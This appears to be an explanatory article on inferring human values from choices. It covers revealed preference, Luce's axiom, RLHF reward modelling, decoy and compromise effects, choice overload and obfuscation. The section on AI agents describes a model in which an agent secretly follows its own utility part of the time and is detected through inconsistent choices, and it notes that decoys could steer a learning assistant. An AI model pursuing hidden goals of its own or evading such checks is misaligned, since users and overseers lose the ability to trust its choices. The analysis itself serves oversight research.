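# Endogenous preferences and the limits of learning human values from observed choices

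## What does it mean to learn a person's values from their choices?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or statements. It is appealing because few people could describe what they want in enough detail for a machine to act on it, but everyone makes choices that can be observed. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s, and AI developers have adopted much of their mathematics.

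A woman gives a shopping program access to her grocery account. The program records what she buys and what else the shop had in stock, and after a couple of years she lets it shop for her. She bought milk 100 times when the shop had both oat milk and cow's milk, and 73 of those times she chose oat milk. To shop for her, sometimes from different shelves, the program needs a rule for inferring what she cares about from what she did. The usual rule treats each purchase as expressing a preference she brought to the shop, one that would have been the same if the shelves had looked different. If the shelves helped to produce the preference, the rule may give the wrong answer when the shelves change.

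### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on what they chose when other options were available. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe, and Samuelson hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). By 1947, according to Isaac, Samuelson allowed that the two approaches could complement each other.

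If a shopper buys one basket when she could have had another for the same money or less, she reveals a preference for the first. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, she can't reveal the opposite preference on another day. Suppose coffee costs $4 and tea $3, and she buys two coffees and one tea for $11, although one coffee and two teas would have cost $10. The next week the prices swap. If she now pays $11 for one coffee and two teas, although her old basket would cost $10, she violates the axiom, and no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

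*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes the results that followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to longer circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In practice, an observer has only a finite list of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function fitting the whole list exists exactly when the purchases pass a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test. So the shopping assistant can check whether its records are compatible with *some* stable ranking.

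Her choices can pass the check even if the ranking doesn't reflect her values. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which summarise what a person chooses, from mental preferences, which are the person's actual attitudes to the options. They imagine someone who, through a faulty rule of thumb, consistently picks whatever makes him least happy. Because his choices are consistent, an observer could easily fit a utility function to them, but it would rank the options that make him least happy the highest.

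Some economists are content with the behavioural kind. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between behaviourists, who think a preference is just a pattern in choices, and mentalists, who think it is a state of mind that helps to cause them. An economist forecasting milk sales can perhaps ignore this dispute, but researchers working on value learning can't, because the assistant is meant to get the woman what she would want, and a faithful summary of her past behaviour might not achieve that.

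### Two versions of one condition

An observer who applies a conclusion drawn from one shelf to another relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Economists use this name for two different conditions.

One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), concerns single choices. If a person picks an option from a large menu (the set of options on offer), and the menu then shrinks but still contains that option, the person picks it again. In symbols, where c(B) is the choice from menu B, if A is part of B and contains c(B), then c(A) = c(B). A shopper who takes oat milk from a shelf of oat, cow's and soy milk should still take it after the soy has sold out. Rubinstein and Salant point out that when someone makes exactly one choice from every possible menu, a ranking that explains all the choices exists if and only if the choices satisfy IIA.

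Sensible people still violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her liking for apples and her manners are the same in both cases, but an observer who recorded only whether she took the apple or nothing would think her preference had reversed.

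The other version allows for people whose choices vary, as most people's do. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed it in the 1950s. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available. The shopper's odds for oat over cow's milk are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. If soy milk becomes available and makes up half of her purchases, Luce's condition requires it to draw from the other two in proportion to their original shares. Oat then falls to 36.5% and cow's milk to 13.5%, which keeps the odds at 2.7 to 1.

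Luce thought of this as the probabilistic form of the older principle, but for decades nobody proved the formal link. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) proved that random choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when the options a person ever picks from each menu are the best ones according to some fixed preference, and the person breaks ties among them with consistent odds.

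### From frequencies to scores

If every option has some chance of being picked, Luce's condition is equivalent to a formula. Each option a has a score s(a), and the probability of choosing it from menu A is

P(a from A) = exp(s(a)) / [sum of exp(s(b)) over every option b in A]

With only two options on the menu this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

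P(a over b) = exp(s(a)) / [exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))]

AI researchers also use a version with a dial on it, the Boltzmann rule, named after a distribution in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are completely random; as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best. All three formulas obey Luce's IIA.

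Running the formulas backwards turns choices into scores. The shopper's odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.70, and the natural logarithm of 2.70 is about 0.99, so oat milk gets a score roughly 1 higher than cow's milk. Equal scores would mean a 50–50 split, and a gap of 2 would mean the shopper chooses the higher-scoring milk about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, because scores of 1 and 0 predict the same purchases as scores of 11 and 10.

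The method is useful because it can predict choices nobody has seen. Suppose the shopper also takes cow's milk over soy 73% of the time. The gaps add up to 2, so the assistant can conclude that she would take oat over soy about 88% of the time, even if it has never seen her choose between only those two.

However, a utility gap of 1 with β = 1 produces the same 73% as a gap of 0.5 with β = 2, so these purchases can't distinguish a careless shopper with a strong liking for oat milk from a careful one with a weak liking. The model also treats the other 27 cartons as noise, but she may have bought them deliberately for a guest who hates oat milk.

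### How AI developers use the rules

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to behaviour that unfolds over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which it would make sense. The behaviour needn't be perfect, since the standard methods, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them, treat people as *approximately* maximising the sum of rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, in one variant, every action amounts to a choice under Luce's rule among the actions available at that moment, with scores that also reflect where each action leads. For example, a shopper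 who walks past a near shop to reach a far one gives evidence about how she values both shops and how much she minds walking.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers have relied on heavily, developers ask people directly what they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's two steps in statistical terms. First, people compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. In the second step, developers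 train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model, in place of the human judges, scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the first step uses the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying consumer choice.

So the formula yields scores, but much of the research does not address whether those scores are values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation.

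The last figure is unsurprising, because Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers citing four well-known works, three of which present forms of RLHF, and they note that utility maximisation comes with the method. The 79% is more informative, because they had already excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and the remaining papers supposedly took values as their subject. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but this is weak evidence because their annotators agreed only 51% of the time on that item.

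"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), one of the four founding papers, states more openly than most that its procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### What the inference takes for granted

The step from "she chose it" to "she values it more" needs at least four things to be true.

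1. The observer knows which options the person considered. If the shopper never noticed the cow's milk on the bottom shelf, her purchase of oat milk is no evidence about how she ranks the two.
2. The person understood the options. Someone who takes a sweetened carton for an unsweetened one reveals a preference for what she thought she was buying.
3. What an option is worth to the person doesn't depend on the rest of the menu or on the frame, meaning features of presentation such as wording or a preselected default. Erna's apple fails this condition.
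4. The preference stays put between the time of the observation and the time when somebody acts on it.

Violations of these conditions may show up in the data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes a case in which people give some comparisons more attention than others. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. The milks meet this condition, with log-odds of 1 for oat over cow's, 1 for cow's over soy, and −2 for soy over oat. If the shopper attends equally to every comparison, a lower level of attention shrinks all the gaps in proportion. If her attention varies, the sum will generally not be zero, and then no set of scores reproduces her choices, although a developer can still fit the model and get scores.

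Other failures cannot be detected from a record of menus and choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and, without reading either, picks candidate A because that file is on top of the pile. An observer who has only the names will wrongly conclude that the employer thinks A is the better candidate. If the observer knew about the pile, they could reorder it and discover the mistake. Rubinstein and Salant take this sort of problem as a reason to record more about each choice, such as the order of the options, rather than to give up on inference.

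Even a clear-headed choice reflects what the person could afford and what she had to trade away. For example, a shopper who buys the cheapest eggs may still care a good deal about the welfare of hens. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists constraints and trade-offs like these among the reasons actions may not match values.

### Where the environment comes in

Economists call a quantity exogenous if it enters their analysis from outside and endogenous if something inside the analysis helps to determine it. In textbook economics, consumers' preferences are exogenous, and the market satisfies them to a greater or lesser degree. An endogenous preference depends on the environment in which a person forms or expresses it. In his 1998 survey *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions help to shape preferences, by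 which he meant the reasons for a person's behaviour other than beliefs and abilities. Anyone who judges an institution by how well it satisfies preferences is therefore using a standard that the institution helped to shape.

The same worry applies to AI systems, which recommend, persuade, and change the choice environment while responding to it. As a result, revealed preferences are "not always exogenous evidence of welfare" (Ruan, 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*).

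"The environment affects preferences" can mean three different things, and they call for different responses. First, the environment may distort how a person expresses a preference she already has. The shopper prefers cow's milk, but she buys oat milk because she is in a hurry and the shop's app lists it first. Her preference for cow's milk is still there to be learned, and the observer needs a better account of how she errs to learn it.

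The app's question may also help to construct a preference on the spot. If she has never compared the two milks, the question and whatever the app shows with it lead her to an answer she didn't have a minute earlier. Correcting for error won't help much in this case, because she had no earlier ranking to recover.

Or it may have a lasting effect on her tastes. After a year of drinking oat milk, she has come to like it, and cow's milk now tastes wrong to her. Her choices may have been accurate evidence first of one preference and later of another, and it is hard to say which preference the assistant should serve.

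A purchase log can look the same in all three cases. Suppose she bought oat milk half the time until the app moved it to the top of the list, and 73% of the time afterwards. The observer could learn more by moving it back. If she keeps buying oat milk at the new rate, something in her has probably changed. If she returns to 50%, the position caused the increase, but it could have been either masking a preference or supplying one. To find out which, the observer would have to present the choice to her in several other ways and see whether her answers agree.

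## How do the other options on offer change what a choice seems to reveal?

A context effect occurs when the choice between two options depends on what else is on the menu. Luce's condition, which all the scoring formulas satisfy, rules out such effects. In practice, people's odds of choosing one option over another do shift with the menu, and researchers have concentrated on three patterns: the similarity, attraction and compromise effects.

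### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Suppose a shopper buys cow's milk half the time and oat milk half the time, and the shop then adds a second, nearly identical brand of oat milk. If she likes all three equally, Luce's condition implies that she will buy each a third of the time. More plausibly, she still buys cow's milk half the time and splits the other half evenly between the two oat brands. The odds of her choosing the original oat brand over cow's milk then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and its score relative to cow's milk falls from 0 to ln(0.5), about −0.69, although she likes it as much as before. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

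The psychologist Amos Tversky explained it in 1972 with a theory he called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If "made from oats" and "made from cow's milk" matter equally to the shopper, each is picked half the time, so the two oat brands together account for half of the shopper's choices.

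Luce's rule and Tversky's theory both satisfy a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto refuted regularity five years later in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982).

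Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, films and television sets, with two numbers describing each option. On one menu, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A third beer, the decoy, cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The cheap beer dominates the decoy, since it costs the same and is better. The expensive beer doesn't dominate it, because it costs more. Students chose decoys only about 2% of the time. Even so, comparisons between groups who saw different menus showed that the option that dominated the decoy gained 9.2 percentage points on average. This is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect. It was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later from menus without decoys. The dominating options had 56% of the choices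 with the decoy and 53% without it. Some students may have repeated their earlier answers.

Huber and colleagues considered several explanations and didn't settle on one. Adding a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality, which might make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should have worked better than one rated 40, but decoys that widened the range further had no larger effect. Perhaps people compare options two at a time and favor one that easily beats another, or perhaps they take the extra cheap beer as a hint that cheap beer is popular.

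An option tends to be chosen more often when it sits in the middle of the menu. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) introduced this compromise effect, using tests on 372 marketing students. For example, a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair got 26% of the choices when it was the simplest of three, and 48% when it was between a simpler model and a more elaborate one. Over 11 such comparisons, an option's share of the choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

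In one of Simonson's cases, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. The menu also described a third battery that they couldn't have. When this third battery was a 10-hour one that never corroded, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and 66% of students took it. When it was instead a 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corrosion, the 14-hour battery was in the middle and only 40% took the 12-hour one.

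Simonson thought that people who can't tell which option they like better pick the one they can best defend. He told some students in his study that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them for reasons. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among these students, which supports his account, since "it beats that one on quality and costs the same" is hard to dispute. He had also predicted a larger compromise effect, but expecting to give reasons hardly changed it.

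### What the formula makes of a decoy

Let A and B be two options that people choose equally often when nothing else is on offer, so that the gap between their scores is 0. Now add a decoy that B dominates, and suppose the shares become 35% for A, 60% for B and 5% for the decoy. If Luce's condition held, a decoy that took 5% would leave A and B with 47.5% each. Instead B has gained ten points, which violates regularity. A developer who fits scores to these choices gets

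s(B) − s(A) = ln(60/35) ≈ 0.54

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts from this gap that people offered only A and B will take B about 63% of the time, but they take it half the time. Collecting more choices from the same menu doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to 0.54.

The learned gap therefore depends on how often the decoy appears. If half of the menus include it, people pick B 110 times and A 85 times out of every 200 choices, and the learned gap is ln(110/85), about 0.26. A decoy that A dominates would presumably push the gap the other way, to −0.54 if the effect is symmetrical. So a person with exactly the same dispositions can appear to favour B, favour A or be indifferent, depending on which decoys appear and how often. A shop can get a shopping assistant to buy more of B by placing a worse version of B next to it while the assistant is learning, without deceiving the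 assistant or tampering with its software.

Simonson's battery study shows the same thing with real data. When the 10-hour battery is on the menu, the 12-hour battery scores ln(66/34), about 0.66, higher than the 14-hour one. When the 16-hour battery is there instead, the 12-hour battery scores 0.41 lower than the 14-hour one. The ranking reverses, and an observer who recorded only the batteries students could choose would not know why.

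A choice between only two options leaves no room for a decoy, but the pairs that reward models learn from can come from larger menus. The developers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. A clearly worse answer in such a batch is in the position of a decoy, and training that treats each pair separately ignores its presence when the other answers were compared. It is less certain that such an answer has a decoy's effect, because chatbot answers are very different from options described by a price and a quality rating.

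### Do the effects survive outside the questionnaire?

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 38 studies in which the attraction effect, by then a favourite of marketing courses and popular books, mostly failed to appear. They suspected that the effect depended on describing every option with numbers, so in some studies they changed only how they presented the options. The table gives the share of people who chose the "target", the option that the decoy is meant to help.

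| Target and its competitor | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gamble against safe gamble | Chance of winning as a number | 21% | 37% |
| The same gambles | Chance of winning as part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Cheaper television against better one | Picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| The same televisions | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |
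| Grape drink against cherry drink | The drinks themselves, to taste | 53% | 39% |
| Volvic water against Penta water | Names and pictures of the bottles | 70% | 52% |

The grape drink's decoy was the same drink at half strength, and Volvic's was a water named Duck Fart. Both decoys seem to have made people less likely to choose the option they resembled, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect, though only the result for water was clearly significant. The fall for the televisions shown as photos didn't recur in a follow-up with about 4,000 people. Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five cases that used only numbers, in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description, and in none of the 27 where people could taste, see or otherwise directly judge at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce five published demonstrations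 with more realistic products. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*.

Defenders of the attraction effect point out that it can't depend on numerals alone, because researchers have found it in animals. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, add that people also show it, though more weakly, when they judge the sizes of geometric shapes. They draw attention to whether a visual attribute is quantitative or qualitative. But a wheel that is 28% shaded still represents a quantity, and using such wheels in the gambles was enough to remove the effect.

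Another reply is that many tests use poor decoys. A decoy should seem clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor, and it's hard to be sure people see pictures that way. In *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a preprint on judgements of visual stimuli, the standard rectangles produced only a weak, non-significant effect. The effect depended on how much more often the decoy lost to the target than to the competitor in pairwise comparisons. Poor decoys explain some failures better than others. A mouldy orange is clearly worse than a fresh one, yet when Frederick and colleagues added a mouldy orange to a choice between an apple and a fresh orange, people chose the fresh orange no more often.

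Much of the dispute is about regularity, that is, whether a decoy can raise the target's share of all choices. The formulas for learning values rely on a stronger assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between two options' shares stays fixed when other options are added. The evidence against a fixed ratio is also stronger. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that similarity, attraction and compromise all robustly change relative shares, while the attraction and compromise effects on absolute shares are weak. Heath and Chatterjee (1995), in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, similarly found that decoys violate IIA throughout but violate regularity only when the target is the higher-quality brand.

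Repulsion misleads the observer just as attraction does. In the water study, the gap between Volvic and Penta shrinks from ln(70/30), about 0.85, to ln(52/46), about 0.12, when the decoy is added. The size and direction of the effect seem to vary with the product, the display and the decoy, so a developer probably can't correct for it by subtracting a single estimate. The attraction effect is most dependable where people choose from tables of numbers, as they do with savings accounts and phone contracts, and it would be a mistake to assume it elsewhere without testing.

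### Letting the menu into the utility

A modeller can drop Luce's condition and let each option have a different utility on each menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build a neural network on this idea. The choice probabilities still come from Luce's formula, but a utility u_j(S), which depends on the menu S, replaces option j's fixed score. It splits into layers:

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + [sum of v_j({k}) over every other option k] + [sum of v_j({k, l}) over every pair of other options] + …

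Here v_j(∅) is the option's base utility, v_j({k}) is what the presence of k adds to or subtracts from it, and v_j({k, l}) is the joint effect of k and l beyond their separate effects. v_j({k}) is positive when k is a decoy for j and negative when k is a close substitute. The compromise effect needs two other options, one on either side of j, so it appears as a positive v_j({k, l}).

The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the menu. On a menu of ten, each option has 512 terms, one for every possible set of companions. Earlier models often kept the number manageable by including only the effects of single companions, or let a neural network mix all orders of interaction together. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each added network layer allows one more order of interaction, and the modeller decides where to stop. On synthetic and real choice data, the model predicts as well as the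 leading alternatives or better, and it shows which interactions are responsible for its predictions.

This is a clear improvement for a shop that wants to predict what will sell if it adds a product, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what the customer values. In the example with A and B, the decoy moves the utility gap from 0 to 0.54. The model can represent this as a bonus of 0.54 for B, a penalty of 0.54 for A, or some of each. The predicted choices are identical in every case, because they depend only on differences in utility within a menu. Determining whether the decoy made B look good or A look bad requires further evidence or a convention.

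Choices don't directly reveal the base utility v_j(∅), which Zhang and colleagues describe as intrinsic, so they give little support for treating it as the person's real value and the rest as distortion. v_j(∅) is the utility of an option on a menu that contains nothing else, and everybody picks the only option from such a menu, whatever its utility. Once there are two options, each one's utility can already include an effect from the other. The equal split between A and B could come from equal base utilities, or from unequal ones that the interaction terms happen to cancel out.

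Sometimes the interaction is part of what the person cares about. Huber and colleagues mention a woman in a small town who is choosing between two hats and doesn't want one that somebody else could also buy. If the shop puts out a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to choose the other. The model would give the duplicated hat a negative interaction term, and an assistant that removed the term as a distortion would choose a hat she doesn't want. The unavailable battery also produces an interaction term, but it's hard to see what the buyer could care about in that case. The decoy beer is harder to classify. If it tells the buyer something about the market, the larger menu may give the better-informed choice. If it only breaks a tie, the buyer has no preference between the two beers for either menu to reveal. All of these cases can look alike in the fitted model. Experimenters could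 help distinguish them by asking people whether they disown such choices when someone points out the inconsistency.

### When the chooser is an AI agent

Context effects also matter for checking whether an AI agent that already makes choices for someone is following that person's preferences. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes to find out from the choices themselves. In his Luce Alignment Model, an agent follows its user's utility u with probability α and its own utility v the rest of the time:

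P(agent picks x from S) = α × u(x)/[sum of u over S] + (1 − α) × v(x)/[sum of v over S]

Here u and v are positive weights, corresponding to exp(s) in the earlier formulas. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. The distinction matters because a badly misaligned agent chooses exactly as an aligned one does until its compliance becomes imperfect.

Each part of the mixture satisfies Luce's IIA, but the mixture usually doesn't. Suppose the user's weights for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, the agent's own are 1, 3 and 16, and α is one half. Offered only A and B, the agent picks each half the time, because the user's 75–25 split and the agent's 25–75 split average to 50–50. When C is added, most of the choices based on the agent's own weights go to C, so the remaining choices of A or B mostly reflect the user's weights. The shares become 32.5% for A,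 17.5% for B and 50% for C, and the odds of A over B rise from 1 to about 1.9. Suleymanov proves that, within the model, the agent's choices satisfy IIA only if α is 0 or 1 or the two utilities are the same up to scale. A violation of IIA therefore indicates that the agent has a different utility from the user's and complies only partly.

An analyst who can also observe the user's choices can work out α, u and v from the violations. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can in general still recover the two utilities, given at least four options, but can't tell which belongs to the user, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α produces the same data.

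The proof assumes that the user obeys Luce's rule. Suleymanov acknowledges this and notes that it is a minor limitation in a laboratory, because an experimenter can invent a user who obeys the rule. Real users often break it, and an agent can then violate IIA by copying them accurately.

The shopper with two brands of oat milk buys cow's milk half the time, however many oat brands there are. If an agent copies her perfectly, its odds of choosing one oat brand over cow's milk are 1:1 when the other brand is missing and 1:2 when it's there, which violates IIA. An analyst who sees only the agent's purchases can fit them very closely with α at one half and two utilities. One utility gives each oat brand a weight of 1 and cow's milk 0.01, and the other reverses this, giving cow's milk a weight of 1 and each oat brand 0.01. Suleymanov calls an agent whose utility reverses its user's "adversarial".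 The analyst would therefore conclude that an adversarial agent was in control half the time, when in fact the agent had chosen just as the shopper would have. The model still fits if a second brand of cow's milk is added, making four options.

A strong decoy effect is less likely to mislead the analyst in this way. If the agent copies a person whose share for B rises from 50% to 60% when the decoy is added, no version of the Luce Alignment Model fits, because adding an option lowers the share of every existing option in both halves of the mixture. The analyst should then reject the model rather than blame the agent. Similarity and compromise effects that leave regularity intact don't rule out the model in this way. The surest safeguard is to observe the user as well, since her own choices would show the same violations.

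An agent's choices can also shift with context when nobody has given it a rival goal. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard and a premium product and varied the description of the purchase, such as whether the buyer was paying with a gift card or thought of the product as a treat. Every model chose the premium product more often after cues that suggested pleasure than after cues that suggested practicality, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The cues changed how the purchase was framed, and the menus had only two options, so the experiment doesn't test for decoys.

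An agent is also unlikely to copy its user perfectly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their "digital twins", language models supplied with each person's answers to more than 500 questions, on 164 new measures. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only 0.20. The paper reports that the twins were too rational, among other distortions. An agent with that fault might choose more consistently than its user and satisfy IIA when she doesn't, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect the fault. Even in Suleymanov's model, an agent that completely ignores its user satisfies IIA.

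## What do choice overload and obfuscation hide from an observer?

Experiments on decoys and compromises mostly use menus of two or three options, which people can take in at a glance. But a typical Western grocery store stocks 285 types of cookie and 275 types of cereal, according to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, and hardly anyone compares them all. The options a person notices and weighs are called the consideration set. Even with a perfect record of a shop's stock and sales, an observer doesn't know any shopper's consideration set.

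Choice overload occurs when a large number of options makes people choose worse, defer the decision or give up. Long menus can shrink the consideration set, the options a person actually considers, because looking takes effort. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* describes the evaluation-cost model, in which the effort of assessing the options rises with their number while each extra option adds less benefit, so people stop looking when it no longer seems worthwhile. Some put the decision off or never start looking.

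Even with a short menu, a seller can get similar results by making the options hard to understand or compare, such as by leaving a fee out of the advertised price or hiding the button that declines an offer. Economists call this obfuscation. It is probably a harder problem for value learning than choice overload, because an obfuscated sale looks like any other sale in the records.

### Too many jams

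In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported the experiment that made choice overload famous. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six exotic jams or 24. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that the larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, against 30% of those who saw six. Everyone who came to the table got a $1 coupon for any jam of that brand, so both groups could buy the same jams at the same price. A log of the shop's stock and prices would not explain the difference.

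Iyengar and Lepper also asked people to choose a chocolate from either six or 30, then let them take either money or a box of chocolates for taking part. Of the people who had chosen from six, 48% took the box, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. A scoring formula would rate the box almost equal to the money for people who had chosen from six, and about 2 points below it for those who had chosen from 30.

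Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 participants and found no choice overload. Scheibehenne's thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, describes two more attempts to replicate earlier results, which brought the total to 850 participants and also found no overload.

Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured each effect as the difference in outcomes between the large and small menus, divided by the standard deviation, with positive numbers meaning overload. The original jam study scores 0.77, but the average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Published studies found more overload than unpublished ones, and older studies found more than newer ones, which would be expected if journals published striking results soonest.

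The individual results varied more than chance would explain, though, and people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations of 7,202 people and found more overload when the menu was complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people mainly wanted to save effort. After they allowed for these four factors, the overall effect was significant. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, since an average over different situations can be near zero while the effect is real in some of them. But researchers who pick the relevant conditions after reading the studies have some freedom to find a pattern, so new experiments are a better test.

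The largest recent study found evidence of choice overload with surprisingly few options. In 2020, researchers working with the Chinese retailer Alibaba varied an automatic message to customers who had asked about a product but not bought it. The message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that among more than 1.6 million people who viewed the message, purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four. About two thirds of the fall came from people who didn't start a new search.

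More choice can increase charitable giving. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people £2.50 each to keep or donate. A longer list of charities raised donations by about 4p, and letting people split the money among several charities raised them by 23p. The longer list made people more likely to avoid deciding, but only when they had to pick a single charity. Yeganloo and colleagues call the general pattern choice deprivation, though they hadn't registered that hypothesis in advance. They contrast their result with a 2023 study of an Indonesian donation platform, where people gave most when they saw three recipients, each with a photo and a story, and less when they saw eight or ten.

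An observer can't assume overload from the length of a menu. An average overload effect of zero doesn't mean that people weigh every option, either. Suppose a shopper has an independent 5% chance of liking each jam enough to buy it. Then about 26% of shoppers would buy something from a display of six, and 71% from a display of 24. If the two displays sell equally well, something has cancelled the benefit of the extra jams. The calculation overstates that benefit because many shoppers want no jam at all, but a larger selection should still help somewhat.

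Both meta-analyses find that choice overload affects people who are unsure what they want, while people with clear prior preferences cope well with long menus. This is probably the most useful finding for value learning. The people who are unsure also have the least settled preferences for an observer to infer from their choices. When such a person buys nothing, it would be a mistake to conclude that she values none of the options.

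### Prices and exits that sellers hide

Competition may not end obfuscation, because an honest seller can fail to win customers by exposing the others. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, explains why. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Half the guests don't think about parking and minibar charges when they book, and each ends up paying $40 more than those extras cost the hotel. The other half avoid the extras. Competing hotels can then advertise the room at $80 and break even.

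An honest hotel might instead offer the room for $100 with fair charges. If it warns unwary guests about its rivals' fees, they learn to avoid the extras and can then get the cheapest stay by booking a rival's $80 room. The honest hotel pays to educate customers who then go elsewhere, so no hotel has a reason to give the warning.

An unwary guest pays $120 in total when she could have booked an equivalent room for $100. She does so only because she misjudged the bill, but the standard rule of revealed preference implies that she likes something about the more expensive hotel enough to pay $20 extra for it.

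*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, 2009) describes obfuscation among retailers that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site. The site ranked retailers by the price of their cheapest, lowest-quality memory, and shoppers were extremely sensitive to that price. Retailers used this memory to attract shoppers and then steered them to better versions, for which demand was much less sensitive to price. A learner that saw only purchases of the better versions would underestimate how much these shoppers cared about money.

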